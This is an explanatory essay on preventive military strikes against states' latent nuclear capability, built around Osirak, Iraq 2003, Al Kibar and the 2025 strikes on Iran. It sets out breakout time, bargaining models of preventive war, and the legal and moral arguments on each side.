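# Preventive attack on latent weapons capability, from Osirak to Iran 2025

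## Preventive attack, latent capability and the four cases

Preventive attacks on weapons programs target weapons a state might later be able to build. In the four cases that dominate the debate about them, the state attacked had no nuclear weapon. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981, before it had started up. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over chemical, biological and nuclear programs that later searches failed to find. Israel destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria, in 2007. In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear plants. Each time, the case for force rested on a forecast that the weapon would come if nobody acted, and that acting by then would be far more dangerous.

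### Prevention and pre-emption

A state pre-empts when it uses force against an attack it believes is about to begin. It attacks preventively when it uses force against a threat that may develop later, while no attack is under way or about to begin.

The textbook example of pre-emption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields on 5 June 1967, after Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. Osirak is the textbook example of prevention. Even in the worst-case estimate on which Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, acted, Iraq was a year or two from a bomb, and Israel's head of military intelligence thought Iraq would need five to ten years just to make the material for one.

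In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, the strategist Colin Gray (2007) distinguishes pre-emption from prevention by who has chosen war. In pre-emption the enemy has already chosen it, and the defender can only try to strike first. In prevention the attacker chooses war because it fears what will happen if it waits. Gray complains that American officials blurred the two after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush promised in 2002 to act "preemptively" even where the time and place of an enemy's attack remained uncertain, which on these definitions is mostly a promise of prevention. Hardly anyone objects to pre-emption, so calling a preventive war pre-emptive gains it some of the same approval. Gray thinks preventive war is occasionally right, but he wants its supporters to defend it openly as preventive war.

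He also describes a weaker variant, "precautionary" war, which a state wages to guard against a threat that it suspects might one day emerge. Precaution and prevention are hard to distinguish in practice. The difference depends on how strong the attacker's evidence was, and in hindsight an attacker that was convinced but wrong looks much like one that only suspected a threat.

### Latent capability and threshold states

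A country has latent capability when it has the materials, plants and knowledge to build a weapon but has not built one. This capability comes in degrees. The 2026 article *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study of Iran's strategy between 2023 and 2025, places a country with a uranium mine and a small research reactor near the bottom of the scale, and one with large enrichment plants, expertise in the relevant explosives and suitable missiles near the top. Many countries have some latent capability and give no sign of wanting a bomb.

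A threshold state is one that could build a nuclear weapon soon after deciding to, but has not built one. There is no agreed figure for how soon. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose roughly three to six months from decision to first device. They also use "latency" more narrowly than most, for capability that builds up as a by-product of peaceful or other military work, and call capability developed deliberately "hedging". The broader usage is safer for judging attacks, because whether a plan exists is usually in dispute.

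Between the 1950s and the 1980s some thirty states explored getting nuclear weapons or the option of them, and most stopped short or turned back. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have done so. The United States influenced several of the states that stopped. It offered some of its allies protection, and in the 1970s it threatened to withdraw protection from South Korea if the South Korean program continued. These cases therefore can't prove that states left alone tend to stop. On this record, though, an advanced nuclear program is by itself a poor predictor of a finished bomb.

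### Two routes to bomb material, and the plants that serve both purposes

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes the two production routes. A reactor irradiates uranium fuel, turning some of it into plutonium, which a chemical plant then separates from the spent fuel. This route was the worry at Osirak and Al Kibar. Alternatively, centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Bombs need a much higher share of that isotope than power stations do. Iran had gone far along this second route by 2025.

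Most of the steps in a nuclear programme are the same whether the aim is electricity or a bomb. A commercial enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can, after some rearrangement, make weapons material, and research reactors produce plutonium whatever their purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which an American government committee wrote in 1946 to prepare for United Nations talks on atomic energy, described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". The committee concluded unanimously that no system of inspection could provide security if nations kept their own plants and merely promised not to build bombs, because each country would suspect the others and that suspicion would be a reason to cheat.

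The world later adopted something close to the arrangement they had warned against. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons keep their own nuclear plants, promise not to acquire weapons and accept safeguards. Safeguards are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA says they are meant to deter the spread of nuclear weapons through "early detection" of misuse.

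As Levite and Dalton explain, the agency's routine safeguards mandate covers nuclear material and related activities, so it normally has no authority to investigate warhead design or missiles. The treaty doesn't define what it means to "manufacture" a weapon, and it lets a member leave on ninety days' notice. A state can therefore get very close to a bomb while inspectors find no nuclear material missing. Levite and Dalton even suggest that a state could use the agency's reports to advertise its progress.

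### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It is the most quoted number in this field and probably the most misunderstood. It covers only the production of the material, "not the bomb's actual construction", as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* puts it. The state would still have to turn the material into a working device, and then into a weapon it can deliver.

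The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) collects US estimates that show how far the two timelines can diverge. The nuclear deal that Iran signed with six powers in 2015 aimed to keep breakout time at a year or more. US intelligence thought the rest of the work would also take about a year and that Iran could do both jobs at once, so a weapon was about a year away. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and by March 2022 the estimate of breakout time had fallen to as little as one week. In April 2022 the estimate for the rest of the work was still about a year. Because the slower job determines when a first weapon is ready, the fifty-fold fall in breakout time had hardly changed that date.

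General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, gave an estimate shorter than a year, telling Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon. He did not explain his assumptions. The one-year breakout figure behind the 2015 deal had a different weakness, because it was based on the assumption that Iran would use its declared, inspected plants, while US officials thought a secret plant more likely.

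Governments watch breakout estimates closely partly because they can count centrifuges and kilograms far more accurately than they can measure progress on a warhead. A better reason is that enrichment plants are large and outsiders usually know where they are. Once a state has its weapons-grade material, it can move it, and the later work needs less space and is easier to hide. On this view, the end of the breakout period is the last moment at which a bomber has an obvious target, even if the weapon itself is a year away. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* attributes the measure's appeal to the deadline it gives policymakers for intervening, but also warns that the measure can mislead. A government that expects to lose track of the material will think it has a week to act, while one that trusts its spies and inspectors to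 detect the later work will think it has most of a year.

### What a state can do, what it has decided, and what it would do with a weapon

A capability warning is a judgment that a state or project can, or soon could, produce a dangerous weapon, whatever it intends. In public argument, such warnings tend to come with two further claims, that the state has decided to build the weapon and that it would do something terrible with it. These three claims are separate, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

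A state's capability is the easiest of them to assess, because inspectors, satellites and purchase records all help. Honest experts still disagree about it, and stealing the target's own internal estimates may make things worse. Levite and Dalton note that Iraqi nuclear scientists seem to have promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible, so a spy who obtained authentic documents recording those promises would have been misled about the program's pace.

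It is much harder to find out what a state has decided, since the evidence may exist only in a few people's heads. There may be no decision at all, because leaders put the choice off or factions quarrel over it, and a new leader or a foreign attack can change the answer in a day. Iran in the spring of 2025 shows how poor a guide capability can be to intent. The public US intelligence assessment held that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons program he suspended in 2003. In May the Pentagon's intelligence agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week". The two assessments are compatible because the first concerns Iran's intent and the second its capability.

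Advocates of early strikes can fairly reply that if outsiders can confirm a decision to build a weapon only when it is too late to respond, waiting for confirmation means never acting. That difficulty is real, but it does not make capability evidence of a decision. Advocates who rely on this argument have to defend acting without such evidence.

Attackers appear to care a great deal about what a state would do with a nuclear weapon, although they can only forecast it. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Its findings run against the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. Attacks were more likely when the attacker believed that the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively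 in other ways. Those beliefs may have been wrong, but their influence helps to explain why no country targets Japan, which has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months.

Some scholars think the fear of nuclear proliferation is overdone. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes the political scientist John Mueller's judgment that the spread of nuclear weapons so far has had "remarkably limited" consequences. If Mueller is right, even a state that can build the bomb and has decided to build it gives its neighbors only a weak reason for war. But his evidence comes from a small number of nuclear-armed states over eighty years, which is a thin basis for ruling out even one nuclear attack.

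### The four cases

| Date | Attacker | Target | Allegation | What existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | The reactor would produce plutonium for Iraqi bombs within a few years | An unfinished French-supplied research reactor under safeguards; experts still dispute its value for weapons |
| From March 2003 | United States, Britain and allies | Iraq and its government | Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear program | No active weapons programs; some old chemical munitions |
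| 6 September 2007 | Israel | Building at Al Kibar, Syria | Syria was secretly building a plutonium-producing reactor with North Korean help | Very likely a nearly finished reactor, as the IAEA concluded in 2011; Syria denied it |
| June 2025 | Israel, joined by the United States | Iran's nuclear sites, along with scientists, commanders and missile forces | Iran was close to a bomb and working on the remaining steps | A threshold capability, including a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent; no weapon and no known decision to build one |

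None of the four targets had a nuclear weapon, but the cases otherwise have less in common than the shared label suggests. The attacks on Osirak and Al Kibar were raids on single buildings. Iraq in 2003 was an invasion followed by years of occupation, and the public case for it relied on chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. In Iran, the attackers targeted a whole industry and the people who ran it.

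The four cases are also a biased sample. Governments have considered such attacks far more often than they have carried them out. The United States, for example, considered striking China's program during the Cold War but did not. Governments that did attack presumably chose cases in which they expected to succeed with bearable consequences, so a strike on a program picked at random would probably have worse results than these four did.

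There are three competing views on what to do about a nuclear program of this kind. The first is that a threatened state should strike before the weapon exists, as Israel is committed to doing under its Begin Doctrine. The second is that force is permissible only against an imminent threat or with outside approval, normally from the United Nations Security Council. The third is that states should rely on inspections, pressure and deterrence. Supporters of these views disagree about whether a government that waits will still be able to act later, whether any government should be the sole judge of its own warnings, and what bombing achieves. According to the Belfer Center's summary of the dispute, advocates expect strikes to deny a state the bomb or at least delay it, while critics expect them to harden its resolve and drive the work underground. If the rival gets the weapon anyway, one side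 thinks the threat of retaliation would keep it from using it, while the other is unwilling to take that risk.

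## The case for striking before a weapon exists

The Begin Doctrine is Israel's policy of stopping hostile states from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, by force if necessary. It takes its name from Menachem Begin's statements in the days after the Osirak raid. The argument for striking early has changed little since then. The American government made a broader version of the argument in 2002, before invading Iraq. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, made an argument close to Begin's when he attacked Iran in June 2025.

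### The case as its advocates made it

Israel announced the raid a day later, and its ambassador passed the announcement to the Security Council. The Government of Israel's *Letter Dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) argues that Israel had to strike before the reactor started up, which it had learned would happen at the beginning of July or September. Israel said that bombing the reactor after that would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of people. No Israeli government could contemplate this, it said, so Israel would have had to look on while Iraq made bombs. At a press conference the next day, Begin raised the number of likely victims to hundreds of thousands. According to Time's *Attack*, he said Israel had faced "a terrible dilemma" and had been about to lose "the last opportunity" to destroy the reactor without those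 casualties.

This deadline came from the reactor's fuel. Begin forecast that Iraq would have three to five bombs within two to four years, so by his estimate the chance to attack would end well before any weapon existed.

Begin assumed that Iraq would use the bombs, and his government cited as evidence a remark by Saddam Hussein that Iraq was building the reactor against Israel alone. The evidence was poor. In a letter held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, a British official traced the claim to an Iraqi text that was reporting what Israelis said about the reactor. The official could find no such statement by Saddam, who had consistently called the program peaceful. Begin may not have needed the quotation. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a paper from the US National Defense University, quotes a Middle East specialist's judgment that Begin found any Arab nuclear capability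 "totally and irrevocably intolerable". A week after the raid, Begin told an American television audience that it would be a precedent, and that every future Israeli prime minister would do the same in similar circumstances.

The American version covered terrorists as well as states. In his introduction to the White House's *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002), President Bush promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". In the chapter titled *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, the administration argued that deterrence had worked against the Soviet Union because Soviet leaders were cautious and broadly content with things as they were. It argued that the leaders of "rogue states" were more willing to gamble with their people's lives, and that terrorists had no territory to retaliate against.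 International law had long accepted force against an imminent attack, usually signaled by an army visibly mobilizing. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons can be used without any such sign, so the administration proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to its enemies' capabilities and aims.

The administration said that it would not use force in every case and that other nations should not use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression. It also said it would improve its intelligence and consult its allies. But it set no standard for how good the evidence had to be, beyond the principle that a greater threat makes a stronger case for acting despite uncertainty.

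Vice President Dick Cheney had already stated an extreme form of that principle in November 2001, according to the journalist Ron Suskind. The occasion was a briefing about Pakistani scientists who might have been helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. In the passage printed by Time, Cheney says that if there is a one percent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind named his book *The One Percent Doctrine* after the remark. He told Democracy Now! that Cheney had separated analysis from action, and that the same rule later governed policy on Iraq.

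The doctrine sensibly holds that even a one percent chance of a nuclear explosion in a city is worth a great deal of money and effort to prevent. But treating that chance as a certainty could mean going to war over it, and a government that goes to war at one percent will be wrong ninety-nine times in a hundred. The doctrine is also easier to defend in its original setting, a possible plot by a handful of people, than as a rule for invading countries.

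*Operation Rising Lion*, Netanyahu's (2025) address on the night of the first strikes on Iran, was more specific than either American text. He said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, had taken new steps in recent months to turn it into weapons, and could have one in a year or in a few months. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, he said, and "when enemies vow to destroy you, believe them". He compared waiting to the appeasement of Hitler, and said that a leader's hardest decision is "to thwart a danger before it is fully materialized". His claim about new steps conflicted with the American assessment of Iran's intentions that spring.

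### Why the last chance to strike may come before proof

Put together, these statements contain an argument in four steps.

The case for striking early starts from the claim that a nuclear weapon protects its owner from attack. Once a state has one, nobody can safely bomb its nuclear plants, and it can do other things under the weapon's protection. The 2002 National Security Strategy warned that rogue states might use such weapons to stop the United States from defending its friends. Advocates also say that the leaders in question can't be deterred, so their argument needs deterrence to work on Washington and Jerusalem but fail on Baghdad and Tehran. These claims are in some tension, but both can be true, because a government that cares about its citizens may well be easier to frighten than one that doesn't. The argument therefore depends on a judgment about particular leaders, and Begin's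 quotation from Saddam shows how shaky the evidence for such a judgment can be.

The targets also get harder to hit over time. A reactor fills with radioactive material that bombing could release, while an enrichment program can move underground or spread over many sites. Past strikes speed this up. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an article from an Israeli security think tank, defends the raids on Iraq and Syria but warns that Israel's enemies have learned from them and made later attacks harder. For that reason, Mintzer (2018) doubted in *Can Israel Still Count on the Begin Doctrine to Stop Nuclear Threats* that Israel could repeat the raids.

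The third step is that intentions can change faster than capabilities, for better or worse. A leader can decide in an afternoon to make bombs with an enrichment plant that took years to build. A government that holds back because its rival has not made that decision is relying on learning of any change in time.

Proponents conclude that the last safe time to strike is before there is proof that a weapon is being developed, because by the time the evidence is conclusive, the reactor is running or the uranium is hidden in a tunnel.

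This is a convincing account of why waiting is risky, but a government can't use it to work out when the last moment to act is. Mordechai Gur, a former Israeli army chief who belonged to the opposition in 1981, accepted that the raid was self-defense but thought the date was wrong. According to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*, he had information that the reactor was further from completion than Begin had suggested, and he thought the air force could have waited until after the election on 30 June. Begin's fear was certainly older than the campaign, since a cable in the National Security Archive (1981) describes a meeting in July 1980 that he devoted entirely to it. But his fear, even if sincere, doesn't show that the raid had to happen when it did, and the public could not check either man's information.

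Other states can use the same four-step argument. Time pointed out that Israel was already a nuclear power, according to a 1974 CIA judgment, and that it allowed no inspectors into its reactor at Dimona. An Arab government in the 1960s could have justified bombing Dimona with the same reasoning Begin used for bombing Osirak. Israel's defenders would answer that it has never threatened to wipe out its neighbors. That is a fair answer, but it is about Israel's intentions, and the argument was supposed to show why a threatened state can't safely rely on an adversary's intentions.

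### The commitment problem

Begin and Netanyahu warned of annihilation, but political scientists have explained why a state might rationally start a preventive war even when nobody wants to annihilate anyone.

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys lives and resources, there should always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They could divide the stakes roughly as the war would have divided them and avoid the losses. A rising state has good reason to offer such a settlement, because it doesn't want a war while it is still weak. A declining state's fear of the future is therefore not enough to explain why it attacks.

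Fearon argues that a rising state can't credibly promise to be moderate later. Once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court or police force will hold it to its word. The declining state will then give in, because a war would go worse for it than before. Both sides can see this in advance. This is a commitment problem, in which two states can't reach a deal they would both prefer to war because one of them will later have a reason to break it. The problem can arise even when neither side is wrong about the other's strength or motives.

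Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.8, and war would cost it 15, so war now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65. After the rival gets its weapon, the declining state's chance of winning drops to 0.5, and war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35.

If the rival would also lose 15 by fighting, it can expect only 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5 from a war today. Any lasting division that gives the declining state between 65 and 95 would leave both better off than a war now, so the rival might promise 70. Once it is stronger, though, the rival can cut its offer to 35, and the declining state will accept because war would bring it no more than that. The promise of 70 is therefore worth only 35 to the declining state, which does better by attacking now and getting 65.

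The example leaves out concessions the rival could make today. In Fearon's full model, the prize produces benefits in every period, and the rival can give up all of the current period's benefits to avoid war. This works only if a large enough share of the prize's total value, *s*, falls before the shift. Peace requires 100*s* + 35(1 − *s*) to be at least 65, so *s* has to be at least 0.46. If the weapon is two years away and the rivalry could last for decades, the rival cannot concede nearly enough today.

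Who makes the offers after the shift matters more. The figure of 35 assumes that the rival makes them and keeps everything the two sides save by staying at peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works through a version in which the declining state makes the offers. It then has to give the rival only what the rival could get by fighting, which is 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35, and it keeps 65. War now is also worth 65 to the declining state, so peace offers it just enough to remove the reason to attack.

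Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides together would lose by fighting. In the example, the shift is worth 30 and the two sides would lose a total of 30 in a war. If the declining state's later chance of winning were 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would keep only 55 by waiting, so it would attack. Attack is therefore more tempting when the shift is large and rapid and the losses from fighting are small. A first nuclear weapon is plausibly a very large shift, and the losses from an air raid can look very small.

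Fearon points out that, oddly, the declining state in this logic attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade the United States, but it might have gained power over the world's oil supply. The fear of blackmail in the 2002 strategy fits this model fairly well, but Begin's fear of a second Holocaust doesn't. That difference matters in judging whether an attack is justified. Losing bargaining power is a real loss, but few people would accept it as a reason to kill. In the Carnegie Council interview *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War*, the political scientist Scott Silverstone says that preventive war is "simply about fear of the future" and should not pass for self-defense. Advocates can reply that fear of the future is reason enough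 if that future includes the nuclear destruction of a small country. But then they have to show that the other side's leaders would use the weapon and couldn't be deterred, which Fearon's model doesn't help to establish.

Fearon and Powell also assume that everyone can see the shift in power coming. But a state chooses whether to start a weapons program, and it may be able to hide one. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) includes both features in its model. If a program would be perfectly visible, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from starting one, and there is no war. If the state can hide the program, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before anyone finds out. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

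This model is the best theoretical support for striking before there is proof. Its unpleasant implication is that a government following it will sometimes attack a state that has no weapons program, and will still have acted rationally by the model's standards. Debs and Monteiro argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013) that something like this happened in 2003. The political scientist David Lake disputes parts of their account of Iraq in a reply on the international relations blog The Duck of Minerva, but he thinks their article adds something new to the theory.

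### What the argument takes for granted

The argument works only if the power shift is real. The drop from 0.8 to 0.5 is given in the example, but a real government has to estimate the shift, often from little evidence. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper that models states as forecasting future power from past and present capabilities, finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. Advocates would rightly say that a program could as easily be faster than expected as slower. Whether this uncertainty favors a strike depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

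The strike also has to remove the shift in power. In Fearon's model, it does so by assumption, because whoever wins the war settles the dispute for good. That assumption fits the conquest of Iraq better than a raid on one building, which leaves the government with its scientists and a new reason to want a bomb. As a crude adjustment to the example, suppose a strike only delays the shift and the attacker has to repeat it at the same cost. The 65 falls to 50 with the second strike and to 35 with the third, which is no better than having waited.

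When the twelve-day campaign against Iran ended, Netanyahu (2025) announced in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* that Israel had removed the threat of nuclear annihilation. But the Israeli analyst Avi Kalo warned in Ynetnews' *The next-generation version of the 'Begin Doctrine'* that much of the enriched uranium might have survived and that Iran might start again in a small hidden plant. He wanted an arms-control effort to follow the bombing. By June 2026 Netanyahu was defending a second round of strikes, carried out that February and March. MNI's *Netanyahu* quotes him as saying that if Israel had not acted, "we would not be here today".

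Many advocates would settle for delay. According to the INSS article, the raids on Iraq and Syria held those programs back for much longer than technical trouble would have. A few years can matter a lot if the target's government changes in the meantime or spends its money on a war. This is a reasonable defense of a strike, but it is more modest than Begin's, and the attacker must hope that some later event ends the program.

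The last assumption is that nothing can replace the missing promise. But Fearon himself argues that a rising state may want to limit or give away the source of its new strength to avoid being attacked. This is impractical in many rivalries. Russia before 1914, for example, could not credibly promise to leave the Balkans alone once its army had grown. It is more practical with nuclear programs, because a state can ship its enriched uranium abroad or fill a reactor core with concrete, and inspectors can check that it has. In the example, such an agreement prevents the fall to 0.5, so nobody has to trust the rival to be generous afterwards.

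Advocates of striking doubt that such agreements hold. Osirak was under safeguards, but Begin's government thought its peaceful purpose was a cover for a weapons program. The 2002 National Security Strategy lists breaking treaties among the traits of rogue states. Netanyahu said that Iran was stalling in its talks with the United States and refused to give up enrichment. These are good reasons to be wary of a weak agreement, but they don't show that every agreement must fail. The model doesn't require an end to all enrichment, only limits tight enough that a state can't build a bomb before others can react.

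Debs and Monteiro's work suggests a better reply, that the threat of attack makes agreements possible. A state accepts limits and lets inspectors in because it expects to be attacked if it doesn't. On this view, Begin's promise about future prime ministers helps Israel most if none of them has to carry it out. The threat has to be conditional, though. If a government expects an attack whether or not it complies, it gains nothing by complying and has good reason to keep inspectors away from plants that an enemy might want to find.

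## The case for requiring an imminent threat or outside approval

Begin, Bush and Netanyahu all assumed that a threatened government should judge for itself when a danger is serious enough to justify an attack. Under the United Nations Charter, a government may make that judgment alone only in an emergency. Before then, it needs approval from the Security Council, which requires votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. Defenders of this rule think that governments are poor judges of their own warnings, and that any right to attack early would also belong to their enemies.

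### The Charter and the Caroline

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territory or independence, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force against a threat to international peace, even one that is years from maturing. States also keep their right of self-defense under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has acted.

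Read literally, Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defense only against an attack that has already started. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell takes roughly this view in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*. Most lawyers think a state needn't wait until it is attacked, and they rely on the Caroline dispute. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the Caroline, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) quotes this test alongside the Pentagon's law of war manual, which accepts a right to respond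 to "imminent attacks".

The raid on Osirak fails Webster's test badly. Begin had been discussing the reactor with the Americans since at least July 1980, so he had most of a year to deliberate.

Some lawyers agree with the Bush administration that modern weapons have made the test outdated. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt proposed a replacement in 2003 and explains it in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). He would let a state strike in the "last possible window of opportunity" to defend itself, even if the attack it fears is some way off. But the enemy must have the capability to attack and have irrevocably committed itself to doing so. If any of these conditions is missing, Schmitt considers the strike preventive, and illegal without the Council's approval.

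American officials have used similar reasoning, and *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* (Anderson, 2026) describes the United States and Israel as having a broader view of self-defense than most other countries. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, objects in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that dropping the requirement of an attack in the reasonably near future makes self-defense "virtually synonymous with preventive war". That seems too harsh on Schmitt's test as he wrote it, since very few enemies have irrevocably committed themselves to attacking. But it describes well what happens when governments keep the last-chance condition and relax the others.

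### The Security Council's verdict on Osirak

Twelve days after the Osirak raid, the Security Council voted 15 to 0 to condemn it, with the United States in favor, according to the Council's voting record. *Resolution 487 (1981)* "strongly" condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from any more such acts "or threats thereof". That wording would cover Begin's promise, made that same week, that future prime ministers would do the same.

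The Council also called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, and the IAEA had testified that safeguards there were working satisfactorily, but this had not protected the reactor. Israel had never joined the treaty, and the Council asked it to urgently put its nuclear facilities under safeguards. It also considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress" for the damage.

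They imposed no sanctions, however, and Israel did not open Dimona to inspectors. The resolution is strong evidence of what governments thought the law was, but it does little to show that the law restrains anyone. Other evidence suggests that governments take the rule seriously, at least when they make legal arguments. According to a Just Security critique of American policy, the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by arguing that Iraq had broken the Council's ceasefire resolution. It did not rely on preventive self-defense as its legal ground, although it had announced its new doctrine only a year earlier.

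### The legal argument over June 2025

Israel explained its attack on Iran to the Council in a letter from its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, which its ambassador circulated as Danon (2025), *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*. Sa'ar called the Iranian threat "existential and imminent". He said that diplomacy had failed and that this was the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". Schmitt uses a similar phrase, but for the last chance to stop an attack. Acquiring nuclear weapons does not necessarily lead to an attack, since most states that have acquired them have never used them.

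In its main legal argument, Israel said that it and Iran had been fighting for years, so another operation needed no new justification. Its foreign ministry made this case in a paper reprinted in JUSTICE (2026), a legal magazine. The ministry added that the strikes would have been lawful even without the earlier fighting, and denied that they were "preventive self-defense". In the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), the United States invoked Article 51 and said it had acted in collective self-defense of Israel after exhausting peaceful measures. The American claim depended largely on Israel's, because helping a state defend itself is lawful only if that state has a right to use force.

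Many international lawyers rejected these claims. Marko Milanovic wrote within hours of Israel's attack that it was "almost certainly illegal", according to Middle East Eye, and that most of his colleagues consider preventive self-defense untenable. Gill concluded that Iran had shown no open sign of preparing a nuclear attack, and that Israel had not exhausted the alternatives, because Iran and the United States were still negotiating. Their next meeting was due on 15 June, two days after Israel struck.

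Schmitt thought that lawyers could reasonably argue either side. He conceded that nobody claimed Iran had a nuclear weapon, but he was willing to count a capability that Iran might soon acquire and then hide underground. As evidence of Iran's intentions, he pointed to its leaders' repeated calls for Israel's destruction, and he argued that a government that makes such threats should bear the risk of being misunderstood. Though appealing, this last argument accepts a record of threatening speeches in place of an irrevocable commitment to attack, a standard that would have made many states lawful targets during the Cold War.

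Just Security's *Indefensible* (2025) criticizes the same step more bluntly. Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and would answer a nuclear attack in kind, and Iran's rulers want above all to survive, so the article calls the idea that they had committed themselves to such an attack "delusional". Israelis can reply that they are the ones who would die if that judgment were wrong. But that reply is hard to reconcile with the law, since accepting it would mean dropping the requirement of evidence that an attack is coming.

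The claim of an ongoing war deserves more attention because the lawyers who make it, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, agree that a strike against a distant threat is probably unlawful. In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), they argue that Israel's 2025 attack on Iran escalated a war that had begun by October 2023, in which Iran supported the armed groups attacking Israel and twice fired missiles at Israel itself. They say that a state already lawfully defending itself needn't wait for its enemy to escalate first. They still think each escalation has to be necessary and proportionate, and they see Iran's nuclear progress as a reason this one might have been.

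*Indefensible* answers that an armed conflict and an armed attack are legally different. Detaining a single soldier can be enough to bring the laws of war into force, because the threshold is set low to protect as many people as possible, but it doesn't entitle anyone to start bombing. If an existing conflict were enough to justify force, Iran would also have been free to attack Israel before 13 June. Cohen (2025), *Jus ad Bellum Applicability During 'Ongoing Armed Conflicts'*, a study of Gaza by a different Cohen, Gal Cohen of University College London, concludes that state practice does not support Israel's broader theory. Schmitt also thinks that a sharp change in the fighting after a lull requires a new justification.

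These replies seem right about the Israeli government's version, which has no obvious stopping point. Israel accepted a ceasefire on 24 June 2025, but when it attacked Iran again in February 2026, the IDF's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) described the attack as part of the same war. Cohen and Shany's version is harder to dismiss, but it would justify attacks on Iran's supply lines to the Houthis much more readily than attacks on its centrifuges.

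### Killing people for what their state might do

The moral case doesn't depend on the Charter, and its best-known statement is Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer thinks the Caroline test is too strict. He would allow a first strike when an enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and when waiting would greatly increase the risk. Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt passes his test.

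Preventive wars don't respond to an imminent threat, and Walzer objects to them because of the people they kill. Soldiers massed on a border are already part of a hostile plan, but soldiers guarding a half-built reactor may never threaten anyone. The attacker kills them for something their government might do years later, and they can't avoid this by behaving differently, because they haven't done anything yet. The objection is even stronger for the engineers and the families living nearby.

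Walzer also answers the argument that fighting early leads to smaller losses than fighting late. Drawing on the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, he argues that a government that follows this reasoning will fight over every shift in the balance of power, and that most of those wars will achieve nothing.

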